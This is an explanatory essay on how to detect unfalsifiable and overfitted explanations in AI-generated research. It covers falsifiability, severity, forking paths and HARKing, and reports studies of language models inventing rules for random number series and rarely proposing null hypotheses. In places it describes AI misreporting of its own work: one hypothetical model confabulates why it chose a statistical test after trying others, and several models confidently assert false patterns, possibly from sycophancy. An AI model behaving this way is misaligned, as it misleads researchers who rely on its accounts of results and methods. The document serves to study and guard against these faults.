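# Detecting unfalsifiable and overfitted explanations in AI-generated research

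## What makes an explanation unfalsifiable or overfitted

An explanation is unfalsifiable when it is compatible with every possible observation. It is overfitted when its author has adjusted it to the details of one set of observations, including their noise, so that it fails on new ones. Philosophers of science and statisticians worked on both faults for decades before large language models existed. These models make the problem more pressing because they can produce a coherent explanation for almost any result within seconds, and an explanation of a random fluctuation reads as well as an explanation of a real effect. Researchers have tested this ability, or run into trouble with it, in random number series, chatbot-assisted grand theories, finance papers, statistical analysis by coding agents, automated laboratory research, neural-network interpretability, models' accounts of themselves,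 and safety incidents.

In an invented example, a team gives a small language model a 200-question arithmetic test before and after training it on a million chess games. The model answers 122 questions correctly before the training and 132 after. The team claims that chess training improves arithmetic, and two colleagues offer to explain why.

One colleague points to chess notation, which names each square by its column and row. A model that has read a million games has had a lot of practice tracking positions, and long sums need the same skill because the digits have to stay in their columns. If this is right, the gain in arithmetic should appear in long sums but not in single-digit ones. A second model, trained on the same games with the coordinates removed, should show no gain.

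The other colleague says that chess reorganises the model's general reasoning. On this account, scores rise where the reorganisation has settled, fall where it is still under way because old and new habits interfere, and stay the same where the two effects balance. A rise of ten answers fits this explanation, but so would a fall of ten or no change.

Neither colleague asked whether the gap could be due to chance. If the chess had made no difference, a gap of ten or more answers in either direction would still turn up about three times in ten, treating the two tests as independent samples.

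### Falsifiability and risk

The reorganisation explanation is usually called unfalsifiable, a term that comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science* (Popper, 1957), the text of a 1953 Cambridge lecture, he traced the idea back to Vienna in 1919. His friends there admired Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology", mostly because these theories seemed able to explain everything in their fields. Popper worked with Adler for a time and once described to him a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory at all. Adler had never seen the child but immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that this case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

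The point of the joke is that if Adler had interpreted each of the earlier thousand cases using his theory, and then counted it as support, the cases showed only that they could be interpreted that way. Popper gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. A Freudian can say that the first suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation. An Adlerian can say that both feel inferior, and that the first needs to prove he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that would contradict either theory, and he came to see this as their weakness, though their admirers considered it a strength.

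Einstein's theory of gravitation was his contrast. It implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so that during an eclipse the stars near the sun should appear slightly displaced. Arthur Eddington's expedition looked for the displacement in 1919 and found it. Had the photographs shown no shift, the theory would have been in ruins. (Popper adds in a footnote that one can get about half of the effect out of classical physics, on a suitable theory of light, so the size of the shift mattered as well as its existence.)

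Popper concluded from this that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that somebody without the theory would have expected to fail. He wrote that "The more a theory forbids, the better it is," so falsifiability comes in degrees. He also insisted that investigators must agree beforehand on which observations would refute the theory, because they can always reinterpret them afterwards. In his view, an unfalsifiable theory can't claim support from evidence until someone puts it in a form that evidence could contradict, but it isn't worthless or necessarily false. He thought Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, and that nearly all scientific theories began as myths.

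The reward for risk is easy to calculate. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. Theory A predicts outcome 7. Theory B spreads its bets evenly and gives each outcome a probability of one tenth. Outcome 7 occurs. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each theory made the thing that happened, is

P(7 | A) / P(7 | B) = 1 / 0.1 = 10.

By Bayes's rule, a reader multiplies the earlier odds by this number. Someone who thought A four times less likely than B (odds of 1 to 4) should now hold odds of 10 to 4 in favour of A, a probability of about 71%. Any other outcome would have reduced A's odds to zero. Real theories leave some room for error. If A gives outcome 7 a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, outcome 7 multiplies A's odds by 9 and any other outcome divides them by 9.

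A theory gains the factor of ten only if someone had reason to favour it independently of the outcome, which matters especially for explanations written after the result. Suppose a writer has ten theories, one for each outcome, and presents whichever fits. Before the experiment, each theory deserves only a tenth of the credence that the ten deserve together, which exactly cancels the factor of ten. The theory presented looks as bold as Einstein's, but the ten together cover the outcomes as evenly as theory B. A language model that is given a result and asked to explain it may well be choosing its explanation this way, and nobody can tell from the one explanation it prints.

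### Repairs, good and bad

The standard objection to Popper, named after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, is that no hypothesis is ever tested alone. A prediction follows from a hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments, samples and background conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagined radio astronomers who measure the orbits of some distant bodies and find that they contradict the best theory of gravity. The astronomers may equally well give up the theory of gravity or the theory of radio optics they used to turn their signals into positions.

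When a prediction fails, scientists have sometimes been right to blame an assumption instead of the theory. Prout's theory held that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so atomic weights should be whole numbers, but chlorine's was measured at 35.5. This refuted the theory only on the assumption that seventeen purification procedures had left a single homogeneous substance. That assumption was false, because natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights.

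Astronomers twice proposed an unseen planet to explain an irregular orbit, and were right only the first time. Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's law required. In 1821, Alexis Bouvard first tried discarding the oldest sightings, but new observations also disagreed with his figures, as Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy* recounts. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and added an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and astronomers proposed another hidden planet, Vulcan. Nautilus' *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* describes how the idea remained attractive even though observations failed to support it. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit. Writing for Serious Science, the philosopher John Worrall credits Thomas Kuhn with observing that scientists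 treat such clashes as anomalies to work on and do not drop a theory at the first one.

Popper knew that a theory can always be rescued from a contrary result, and said that doing so lowers its scientific standing. That is too harsh on Le Verrier. Lakatos offered a better rule, which judges a series of theories rather than a single theory. A series is progressive if each new version rules out more than the last and some of the additional predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new version only redescribes the awkward result to remove the contradiction. Le Verrier's proposal of Neptune meets both conditions for progress. His proposal of Vulcan meets the first, since it gave observers something to look for, but not the second, because they never found the planet.

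Suppose that, in the chess case, the single-digit sums also improved. The first colleague could answer that those questions came with long instructions, in which position matters too. That is a decent repair if the colleague adds that the gain will vanish once the team shortens the instructions. Saying that positional skill "sometimes generalises" would be a bad repair. A drawback of Lakatos's rule is that it takes time, because one often cannot tell on the day of a repair whether it will prove fruitful. Lakatos held that every theory has counterexamples from the start and that nobody should discard a theory until a better one is available.

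In the public talk *A new way to explain explanation*, the physicist David Deutsch (2009) asked for explanations that are "hard to vary", a criterion one can apply straight away. *Book Review*, an online review of his later book *The Beginning of Infinity*, says that a good explanation accounts for the observations and would stop doing so if its parts were changed. The Greeks explained winter by the time that Persephone, the goddess of spring, spent in the underworld. A discussion on the podcast Naval replaces Persephone with Nike and Hades with Jupiter, and the predictions stay the same. Nobody can swap parts of the explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis and keep its predictions. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch adds that the tilt theory was first meant to explain the sun's changing height over the year, and that the same theory, unchanged, also explained why the hemispheres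 have opposite seasons and why the polar summer has a midnight sun.

Simplicity alone does not seem to protect an explanation against unfalsifiability, though some readers equate Deutsch's "hard to vary" criterion with Occam's razor. In *David Deutsch*, a forum thread about the talk, one commenter took "hard to vary" to mean "lacking unnecessary details". Another answered with "Everyone just acts in his own interest", which has no unnecessary details but fits any behaviour. Deutsch's criterion also provides no way to measure how easily an explanation can be varied, so two people can disagree about it, and a fluent writer can make an easily varied explanation look hard to vary. A reader can still use it as a quick first check by putting the opposite mechanism into the explanation and seeing whether the conclusion survives.

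### Tests that would have found the mistake

A claim can be falsifiable and still lack evidence because nobody has properly tested it. The column explanation, for example, rules out a gain on single-digit sums. If the team checks only long sums, where it already knows there is a gain, it hasn't tested the explanation.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo judges evidence for a claim by how severely the claim has been tested. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2022; first published in 2018), she takes the word "severity" from Popper, who in her view never defined it adequately. Her minimal requirement is that data that agree with a claim are no evidence for it if the method was practically bound to find agreement whether or not the claim was true. She calls such cases "bad evidence, no test". *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025) treats support as a matter of degree.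 Data support a hypothesis to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed its falsity, or a specific flaw, had there been one.

Mayo gives the example of a cancer medicine scandal at Duke University, where Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins built a model to predict which chemotherapy would work for which tumour. Over 100 patients signed up for trials between 2007 and 2010. The normal safeguard against overfitting is to build a model on one part of the data, the training set, and check it on a separate part, the test set. A student who worked on the project later described how the developers kept the samples that fitted best in this check and removed more than half of the original samples. The model then did very well on the remaining samples. When researchers at another cancer centre repeated the work and kept the two sets apart, the model's predictions were no better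 than chance. Potti objected, correctly, that they had not used his method, but that method was flawed because it had almost no capacity to show that the model was unreliable.

Severity differs from probability. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probable long before 2012, when they could first call it well tested. Critics reply that hardly any grand theory passes a strict severity requirement. Newton's theory passed two centuries of tests, but it would also have passed them if general relativity were true, so none of those tests was severe against that alternative. Mayo disputes the critics' conclusion. Either way, the objection applies mainly to sweeping theories and much less to the modest claims that fill most research papers, where one can list the likely errors and check for each.

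Statisticians commonly use the p-value to guard against mistaking noise for an effect. It is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. In the chess case it is about 0.3. The hypothesis that there is no effect is called the null hypothesis, and many fields by convention treat a p-value below 0.05 as "statistically significant" evidence against it. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the result is due to chance, but that probability also depends on how plausible the effect was before the result. Gelman (2014), in *I didn't say that! Part 2*, reported with some embarrassment that this misreading appeared in the second sentence of the magazine version of his own article about misused statistics.

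A threshold of 5% means that one test in twenty will give a false positive when nothing is going on. Suppose the team runs a larger arithmetic exam with twenty kinds of question, chess has no effect on any of them, and the team tests each kind separately. Each test has a probability of 0.95 of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, all twenty find nothing with probability 0.95^20, which is 0.36. So the probability of at least one false positive is

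1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

The team is more likely than not to get a false positive showing that chess improves, say, subtraction with negative numbers, and a language model will readily generate an explanation for why chess improves that skill and not division. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the chance of at least one false positive falls to just under 5%.

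The psychologist Mark Rubin thinks researchers apply this correction too readily. *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) gives the example of a study of mathematics scores by gender, age and social class. Each expected difference has its own theoretical basis, so the three tests bear on three separate claims, and Rubin sees no reason to make each test stricter because of the others. This reasoning is sound for separate claims, but it does not apply to the chess team, which would have taken a hit on any of the twenty kinds of question as evidence for the same claim.

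### Forking paths

To try analyses until one gives a small p-value, and then report that one, is p-hacking. Most researchers know that they should not do it and believe, often correctly, that they do not. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, showed that the same damage can occur with a single analysis. They distinguish four procedures, where y stands for the data, T for the test, and φ for all the choices an analyst makes about exclusions, categories, subgroups and comparisons:

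- T(y): there is only one possible test, and the analyst runs it.
- T(y; φ): many tests are possible, and the analyst fixes the choices before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the analyst runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the analyst runs many tests and reports the best. This is fishing, or p-hacking.

Researchers accused of the fourth procedure tend to defend themselves as if they had followed the second, but Gelman and Loken think that most of them followed the third. They imagine a study of whether Democrats do better on a math problem about health care and Republicans on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either analysis would seem to the researcher like the one the theory calls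 for.

The published cases are almost as flexible. In 2011 Daryl Bem reported evidence of extrasensory perception. Over 100 sessions, students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance (p = 0.01). There was no effect for other pictures. Bem said he had predicted the erotic effect from earlier work. Gelman and Loken did not doubt him, but they pointed out that other results would also have had an explanation. Better guessing in the second half of the session would have counted as learning, better guessing in the first half as fatigue, and guessing worse than chance as interference from arousal. Independent attempts to replicate the result failed. Two papers published in one journal in 2013 linked women's menstrual cycles to the colour of their clothes and to their votes. Both found statistically significant results, but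 one compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days, while the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25.

The meaning of a p-value depends partly on analyses the researchers never ran. A p-value describes what would happen in other samples if there were no effect, and that depends on how the analyst would have handled those samples. If the analyst would have changed the analysis to suit each sample, a result significant at the 5% level can turn up far more than 5% of the time even when there is no effect. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with the researcher who admits all this but replies "we found what we found", and had themselves often noticed interesting patterns only after looking at the data. They advise treating such findings as exploratory. To get a valid p-value, they recommend preregistration, which means publicly committing to a hypothesis and an analysis before the data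 exist.

In *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman described the fear that language models would make data analysis more mindless, and also suggested that a purpose-built assistant could track the alternatives that human analysts forget. Both are plausible because trying another analysis now takes almost no effort.

### Hypotheses that come after the results

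A post-hoc explanation is one devised after the result was known. Devising one is not dishonest, but it can be used dishonestly. The psychologist Norbert Kerr called the dishonest use HARKing, which he defined in *HARKing (Hypothesizing After the Results are Known)* (1998) as presenting a post-hoc hypothesis in a research report as though it had come first. In a short summary of *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin compares it to the Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn, paints targets around the holes and shows his friends what a good shot he is. Kerr listed twelve possible harms. The most serious is that a theory is built to explain a fluke, which makes the fluke much harder to discard.

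The forum post *Why Can't We Hypothesize After the Fact?* uses a counting argument to explain why it matters whether a hypothesis comes before or after the data, even if the hypothesis and data are identical. Infinitely many curves of a suitable degree pass through any given set of points, and nearly all of them miss the next point. Fitting the known points is therefore weak evidence for a curve, but hitting a point that wasn't used to choose it is strong evidence, because almost every bad curve would miss. One commenter objected that hypotheses in ordinary language behave more like computer programs, among which short and simple ones have many equivalent versions, so a randomly chosen explanation that fits the data ought to generalise well. On this view, the danger comes from how people search, starting with one idea and patching it step by step until it fits. This is a fair description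 of overfitting, and many conversations with chatbots follow the same pattern.

The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober suggested in 2004 that accommodation, the fitting of a theory to data already in hand, is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A scientist can guard against overfitting by penalising extra complexity or by holding some data back from the fit. Mayo agrees that the same data can sometimes both suggest a claim and test it stringently. Fitting an explanation after seeing the data is therefore only a warning sign that the explanation may be flexible enough to fit noise.

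Rubin goes further and argues that most HARKing does no harm. In his example, researchers have some students eat an apple every day for a week, measure various outcomes, and find that mood has improved. They then search the literature, learn that vitamin C improves mood and that apples contain a lot of it, and write up the hypothesis as if they had held it from the start. Readers are misled about when the hypothesis was formed, Rubin says, but they can still judge the vitamin argument without the new result, then use the result to raise or lower their confidence. The hypothesis rests on earlier theory and evidence, so it cannot have been fitted to noise in the sample. His earlier paper, *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (2017), distinguished three practices: building a new hypothesis from the results, retrieving one from the literature afterwards, and leaving out hypotheses that failed.

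Rubin's argument works well against the view that a late hypothesis is worthless, but it is weak on the literature search. If the apple-eaters had slept badly instead, the same researchers could have searched for papers about sugar. Rubin concedes that researchers can deduce a potentially infinite number of hypotheses from existing theory to match any result. He calls this flexible theorising, which he distinguishes from overfitting, and relies on two protections against it. Researchers should disclose how many outcomes they tested, and readers can recognise a poor rationale. The second protection worked fairly well when good rationales were hard to write. Now that a language model can write a competent rationale, with references, for apples improving mood or for apples ruining sleep, readers can no longer learn much from the quality of the rationale.

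### Hallucination and confabulation are different faults

People who worry about language models in research are often thinking of hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. In the chess case, the model might cite a nonexistent paper on chess and arithmetic, which readers can catch by searching the literature.

Confabulation is a sincere-sounding account of causes or reasons that does not describe what actually happened. Suppose a model carries out the statistical analysis and reports that it chose its test because of the sample size, when in fact it had tried three other tests and found nothing. The sample size may be correct and the reason a respectable one. To catch the confabulation someone has to compare the account with a record of what the model did. (Usage is loose, and some writers call every false statement by a model a confabulation.)

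An overfitted explanation can come with correct figures, real references and an honest description of the analysis. For example, a report might say that chess helps with sums that carry a ten and have an answer above 500, because the model improved on those sums, but the pattern disappears in the next batch of questions. Checking facts won't reveal this problem, nor will it help with the reorganisation explanation, which contains hardly any facts to check.

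### Four questions to ask of any explanation

1. What result would have counted against it? For the column explanation, a gain on single-digit sums would have. Its author should write this down before anyone looks. The author of the reorganisation explanation has nothing to write.

2. How many alternatives did the researchers try? This covers hypotheses, subgroups, exclusions and versions of the test, and also the ones they would have tried if the data had looked different. One significant kind of question out of one is a finding, and one out of twenty is what chance delivers on average.

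3. Would the same procedure have explained noise or the opposite result? Anyone with access to the model can find out. Tell it that the chess-trained model scored ten answers lower, or give it scores from a random number generator, and ask for an explanation. If the answer is just as confident, the confidence in the original answer carried no information.

4. Does it predict new data? The chess team can write more questions and train a second model on games without coordinates. Another 200 questions would not settle much, however. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rise from 61% to 66% at the 5% level, the team needs about 1,450 questions before the chess and as many after it.

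## Models asked to explain random numbers and to propose hypotheses

The most direct way to test whether a model would explain noise is to give it random data. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five language models short series of whole numbers, some of them random, and asked for the rule behind each. The title refers to Francis Bacon's "idols of the tribe" (1620), which include the human habit of supposing more order in the world than there is.

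### Rules for numbers that have none

The team prepared 724 series of eight kinds. Three kinds follow an exact rule: arithmetic series (8, 9, 10, 11, 12), geometric series (each number is a fixed multiple of the last), and series whose gaps grow steadily (4, 7, 11, 16, 22). Three more are the same except that one number is off by one. A program generated the last two kinds at random. For one it picked numbers from 1 to 99, and for the other it picked numbers so that each exceeded the one before. Each model received the first five numbers of a series and the instruction "Please explain the regularity in the following number series in one sentence".

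Three of the models (o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, answer directly. All five found the rule in every arithmetic series. On average, they gave a rule that contradicted the numbers for 73% of the 100 series of unrestricted random numbers. The table shows how many of these series got each kind of answer. Its last column comes from a second prompt that permitted the answer "random".

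| Model | Answered "random" | Gave a rule that fits | Gave a rule that does not fit | Answered "random" when the prompt permitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 28 | 24 | 48 | 87 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 29 | 57 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 14 | 69 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 92 | 83 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 86 |

The false rules can be very specific. For the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 answered that each number comes from reversing the digits of the one before and then adding or subtracting 29 in turn. Checking this takes a minute:

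- 54 reversed is 45, and 45 + 29 = 74, which is correct.
- 74 reversed is 47, and 47 − 29 = 18, but the series has 24.
- 24 reversed is 42, and 42 + 29 = 71, but the series has 5.
- 5 reversed is 5, and 5 − 29 = −24, but the series has 23. (Writing 5 as 05 gives 50 − 29 = 21, which is closer but still wrong.)

The rule fits one step out of four. It is perfectly falsifiable, and the numbers that refute it were in the prompt.

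Some of the answers that passed are overfitted. For 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, Gemini's rule was that the series starts with 2 and 33, and that from then on the nth number is the square of 2n − 3, plus two if n is odd and at least five. The researchers counted such answers as correct because they fit the series, and this one does give 9, 25 and 49 + 2 = 51. But it takes the first two numbers as given and adds a special clause for the fifth. It predicts 81 as the next number, which has a 1 in 99 chance of being right, and then 123, which is impossible because the program only picked numbers from 1 to 99. A rule that fits can always be found, since a polynomial of degree at most four passes through any five points in a series. The published success rates therefore overstate the models' performance. If every rule for a random series counts as a mistake, the average error rate rises from 73% to about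 87%.

o3 graded all the answers, including its own, but this was less of a problem than it sounds. In a trial on 21 answers that the researchers had marked by hand, o3 disagreed with them only once about whether an answer was acceptable. It also rejected 48 of its own 100 answers on the random series, so it could often recognise that a rule it had produced was false. However, the grading prompt described how each series was produced, which must have made the errors easier to spot.

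The second prompt added one sentence, telling the model that it could call the series random if it found no significant regularity. The share of random series that the models called random rose from 13% to 76% on average. They still found the rule in every arithmetic series, and in slightly more of the other regular ones than before. Gemini's answers hardly changed, however, and when the random numbers rose steadily, the five models called only 36% of the series random. Even o3 and o4-mini made more mistakes on the series with one wrong number than on the random ones. In a typical error, o3 described 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 as adding eight each time, although the last step is seven. Research data look more like these nearly regular series than like random integers, so the added sentence probably helps least with the data for which researchers would most need it.

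All five models date from April 2025 or earlier, and Ishikawa and colleagues warn that later ones may behave differently. The models' error rates are therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Repeating the test on a current model would cost almost nothing, but a coding agent would make a more serious form of the mistake if it reported a significant effect in null data, where the effect is known to be absent.

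### Hypotheses that predict no effect

Before they have any data, scientists also have to allow for the possibility that there is nothing to find. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used o3-mini to extract the scientific puzzle, background and hypotheses from each. They then gave 26 language models only the puzzle and background, and asked each model to propose as many hypotheses as the preprint had.

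The researchers counted substantive null hypotheses, which are hypotheses whose author expects to find no effect. They did not count the null hypothesis that every significance test has, whether or not anyone writes it down. One puzzle was how the political mix of people's social media feeds over six months relates to their feelings about the opposing party. The human authors proposed that changing the mix would make no difference, because partisan dislike rests on stable identities. GPT-4o's hypothesis was that more content from the other side would reduce the dislike, and o3's was that such content would reduce it among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

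A finding of no average change would count against GPT-4o's hypothesis but not against o3's, since changes in weak and strong partisans could cancel out. In this respect o3's hypothesis resembles the reorganisation explanation of the chess result, but it makes a prediction for each group, so a study that separated weak from strong partisans could refute it.

Human authors proposed a substantive null in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In a sample of 10,000 papers, human authors proposed a substantive null for 103. Llama 3.1 8B, the closest model, did so for 33, o3 for 2, and its predecessor o1 for 1. Models were somewhat more likely to propose a null for puzzles where the human authors had, but no model proposed one for 90.6% of those puzzles.

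The count depends on a text classifier that makes about five mistakes per thousand in cross-validation. False alarms at that rate could distort a count of something this rare, but they must be far less common on model-written text, at least, because the classifier flagged only one response in 10,000 from o1.

A more serious problem is that the authors had information the models lacked, from experience, preliminary results and, by the time they wrote the preprint, final results. Some of the human nulls may be post-hoc explanations for an effect that failed to appear. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and show that the gap persists when models get the paper's whole introduction or can search the web. It also persists for journal articles from 2026 that have no preprint, where humans proposed nulls in about 1% of cases and no model exceeded 0.35%. None of these checks gives a model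 the authors' unpublished results, so part of the gap may come from missing information rather than from a tendency of the models to avoid nulls.

Both rates are also very low. Surely far more than one paper in a hundred concerns an effect that turns out not to exist, so human authors show little restraint either. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, show even less.

The reasoning models' hypotheses were as diverse as those of the human authors, but models that answer directly tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same puzzle. The team also asked authors to rate hypotheses that models had generated from the authors' own papers. 5,259 authors supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea. They were most willing to pursue hypotheses that they considered probable and that resembled their own work. Novelty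 mattered less than half as much as probability. If scientists choose this way among suggestions that already lack nulls, they are unlikely to add nulls themselves.

Bao and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that state no null result or hypothesis had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and rose more in medicine, where AI is more widely used. The timing suggests that language models contributed, but the analysis cannot identify which papers involved one, and abstracts rarely show whether a null was the starting hypothesis or the eventual finding. The team ruled out the possibility that models remove null statements when polishing text. They had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, and the rate of null statements did not change.

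### Models as judges of ideas

If models propose too few nulls and too many weak ideas, a second model might filter the output. Bao and colleagues gave three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the web) the same rating scale as the scientists. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' was never above 0.35 on any dimension, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, but the models rated almost everything in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. Telling the models to use the extremes increased the spread of their ratings by only a third of a point.

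The judges also rated model-written ideas as more novel. DeepSeek R1 gave them an average of 7.30, compared with 6.20 for the human authors' hypotheses, and Gemini gave them 6.67, compared with 4.36. Scores for feasibility and probability did not differ significantly. The scientists in the survey rated only the models' hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether the judges were wrong. For the benchmark *IdeaTaste* (2026), blinded experts compared proposals by six newer models with papers that human researchers went on to publish. The models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst, so a judge that rewards unfamiliarity may well be rewarding the weakest ideas.

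Experts often disagree with each other too, which makes the model judges' low agreement with them less damning. In reviews from 46 conferences, two independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. When the model judges compared two hypotheses directly instead of scoring each, they matched the scientist's preference in 53% to 61% of cases, though their choices shifted when the researchers rephrased the question. A smaller model that the team trained on the scientists' ratings reached 69% on novelty in biology, so models can evidently learn some of what experts value, which the untrained judges had not done.

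*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) collected human judgments more carefully. The benchmark tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely above chance. The team then kept only the pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about. For the 92 remaining pairs, the team estimates that other experts would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

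The models scored between 41% and 60%. Only the best, Claude Fable 5, was distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both sides, since the humans spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models had few tokens and no web search. That could explain low scores in general, but the humans were similarly rushed and still did much better.

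One error that Baig and colleagues traced was that the models focused on how well each proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the pattern resembles the one in the number series, where the models also took the question as given and looked for whatever answered it.

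### A selection step that helped

A preregistered study by Yang and Shi (2026), *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, found more encouraging results. They had models propose hypotheses whose truth can be looked up. They mainly used NAS-Bench-201, a table of how well every design in a family of small neural networks performs. Each hypothesis states that changing one part of the network helps more, or less, when another part has a certain setting. Of the 1,740 such claims, 198 are true.

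In the simplest setup, Claude Sonnet proposed ten claims at once, and 79% were true. In the setup that worked best, it drafted thirty claims and then, in a separate call, chose ten that it considered likely but expected other models to doubt, as instructed. Of the chosen claims, 83% were true.

The rise from 79% to 83% is small, and it was not the main measure. Yang and Shi wanted claims that are true and also not obvious, so they scored each run by its excess truth,

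R = Σ (T − π),

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the probability that a panel of other models gave it, after calibration. A true claim that the panel rated at 0.3 adds 0.7 to the score, while a false one subtracts 0.3. Selection raised R by 1.77 per run, and all three preregistered comparisons gave p < 0.001. They shared the same 24 runs, however, and much of the gain came from about ten claims that turned up again and again. Once the analysis allows for this repetition, the 90% interval for the gain widens to between 0.38 and 3.30. The result also covers only one model on one benchmark, published in 2020, about which Sonnet may have learned a good deal in training.

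Selection could not have fixed the shortage of nulls, because all 1,740 claims predict a difference in one direction or the other. The claims form 870 opposite pairs, and in 672 of those pairs (77%) neither claim is true. The right answer for those pairs would have been "no consistent difference", which the format did not allow.

Yang and Shi also had an optimiser adjust the prompts and steps of the process to raise the novelty and quality scores that a model judge gave the hypotheses. The scores rose, but the share of true hypotheses fell by 46% to 68% across all three generating models and both benchmarks. This is the strongest evidence that selecting hypotheses by a model's scores does harm, because the hypotheses could be checked against the truth.

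Their own first measure of surprise was faulty too. It favoured claims in one direction, and it made Claude models appear to benefit from reading some cheap experimental results before proposing hypotheses. This apparent benefit passed a preregistered test but disappeared when they rescored the runs with a corrected measure. Preregistration had kept them from choosing the analysis after seeing the results, but it didn't ensure that the measure was sound.

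### Why models seldom answer "there is nothing here"

The first cause Bao and colleagues suspect is the training text. Scientists publish positive findings far more readily than null ones, so a model trained on the literature sees few claims that an effect is absent and may produce even fewer. This explanation fits the hypothesis study well. It is less obviously relevant to the random integers, though published number puzzles nearly always have an answer, which would similarly teach a model to expect a pattern.

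Another possible cause is sycophancy, a tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. It can arise when developers take a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. If sycophancy were the main cause, base models should propose more nulls than their instruction-tuned versions. Bao and colleagues compared three pairs. The tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B proposed 71% and 91% fewer nulls than their base models, but the tuned version of OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. Bao and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern. That is fair for three small models, but two large drops and one negligible rise suggest that some developers' training does reduce the number of nulls.

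Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) offer a more general reason in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They argue that inquiry has two stages, coming up with an explanation and testing it, and that language models carry out only the first. The experiments support the weaker claim that models can do some of the checking but often leave it out unless given it as a separate task. When o3 acted as grader, it rejected two thirds of its own rules for random series, and Sonnet's hypotheses improved when it chose among them in a separate call.

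The best-supported cause is the prompt, because it is the only one that an experiment has varied while keeping the models the same. "Explain the regularity" presupposes that there is one, and adding a sentence that withdrew this presupposition had a large effect on four of the five models. The hypothesis study has a similar weakness. Its prompt asked for "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses and told the models to be creative, which does not encourage them to predict no effect. Bao and colleagues varied the background material and the sample of papers but not this wording. They doubt that asking models to say "no" more often would be enough, and point out that their judges barely responded to encouragement to give extreme scores, but that result is about judging rather than proposing hypotheses. A simple experiment would settle the matter for hypotheses by giving the same models the same puzzles,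 with "publishable" removed from the prompt and a sentence added to say that "no effect" is an acceptable prediction.

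## Grand theories written with a chatbot

In the experiments with random numbers and hypotheses, each model answered a single prompt, but a chatbot and a user can also build a theory together over a long conversation. Some people without scientific training have ended such conversations certain that they had made a historic discovery. Their theories are often unfalsifiable because nobody has defined the central terms in a way that can be measured.

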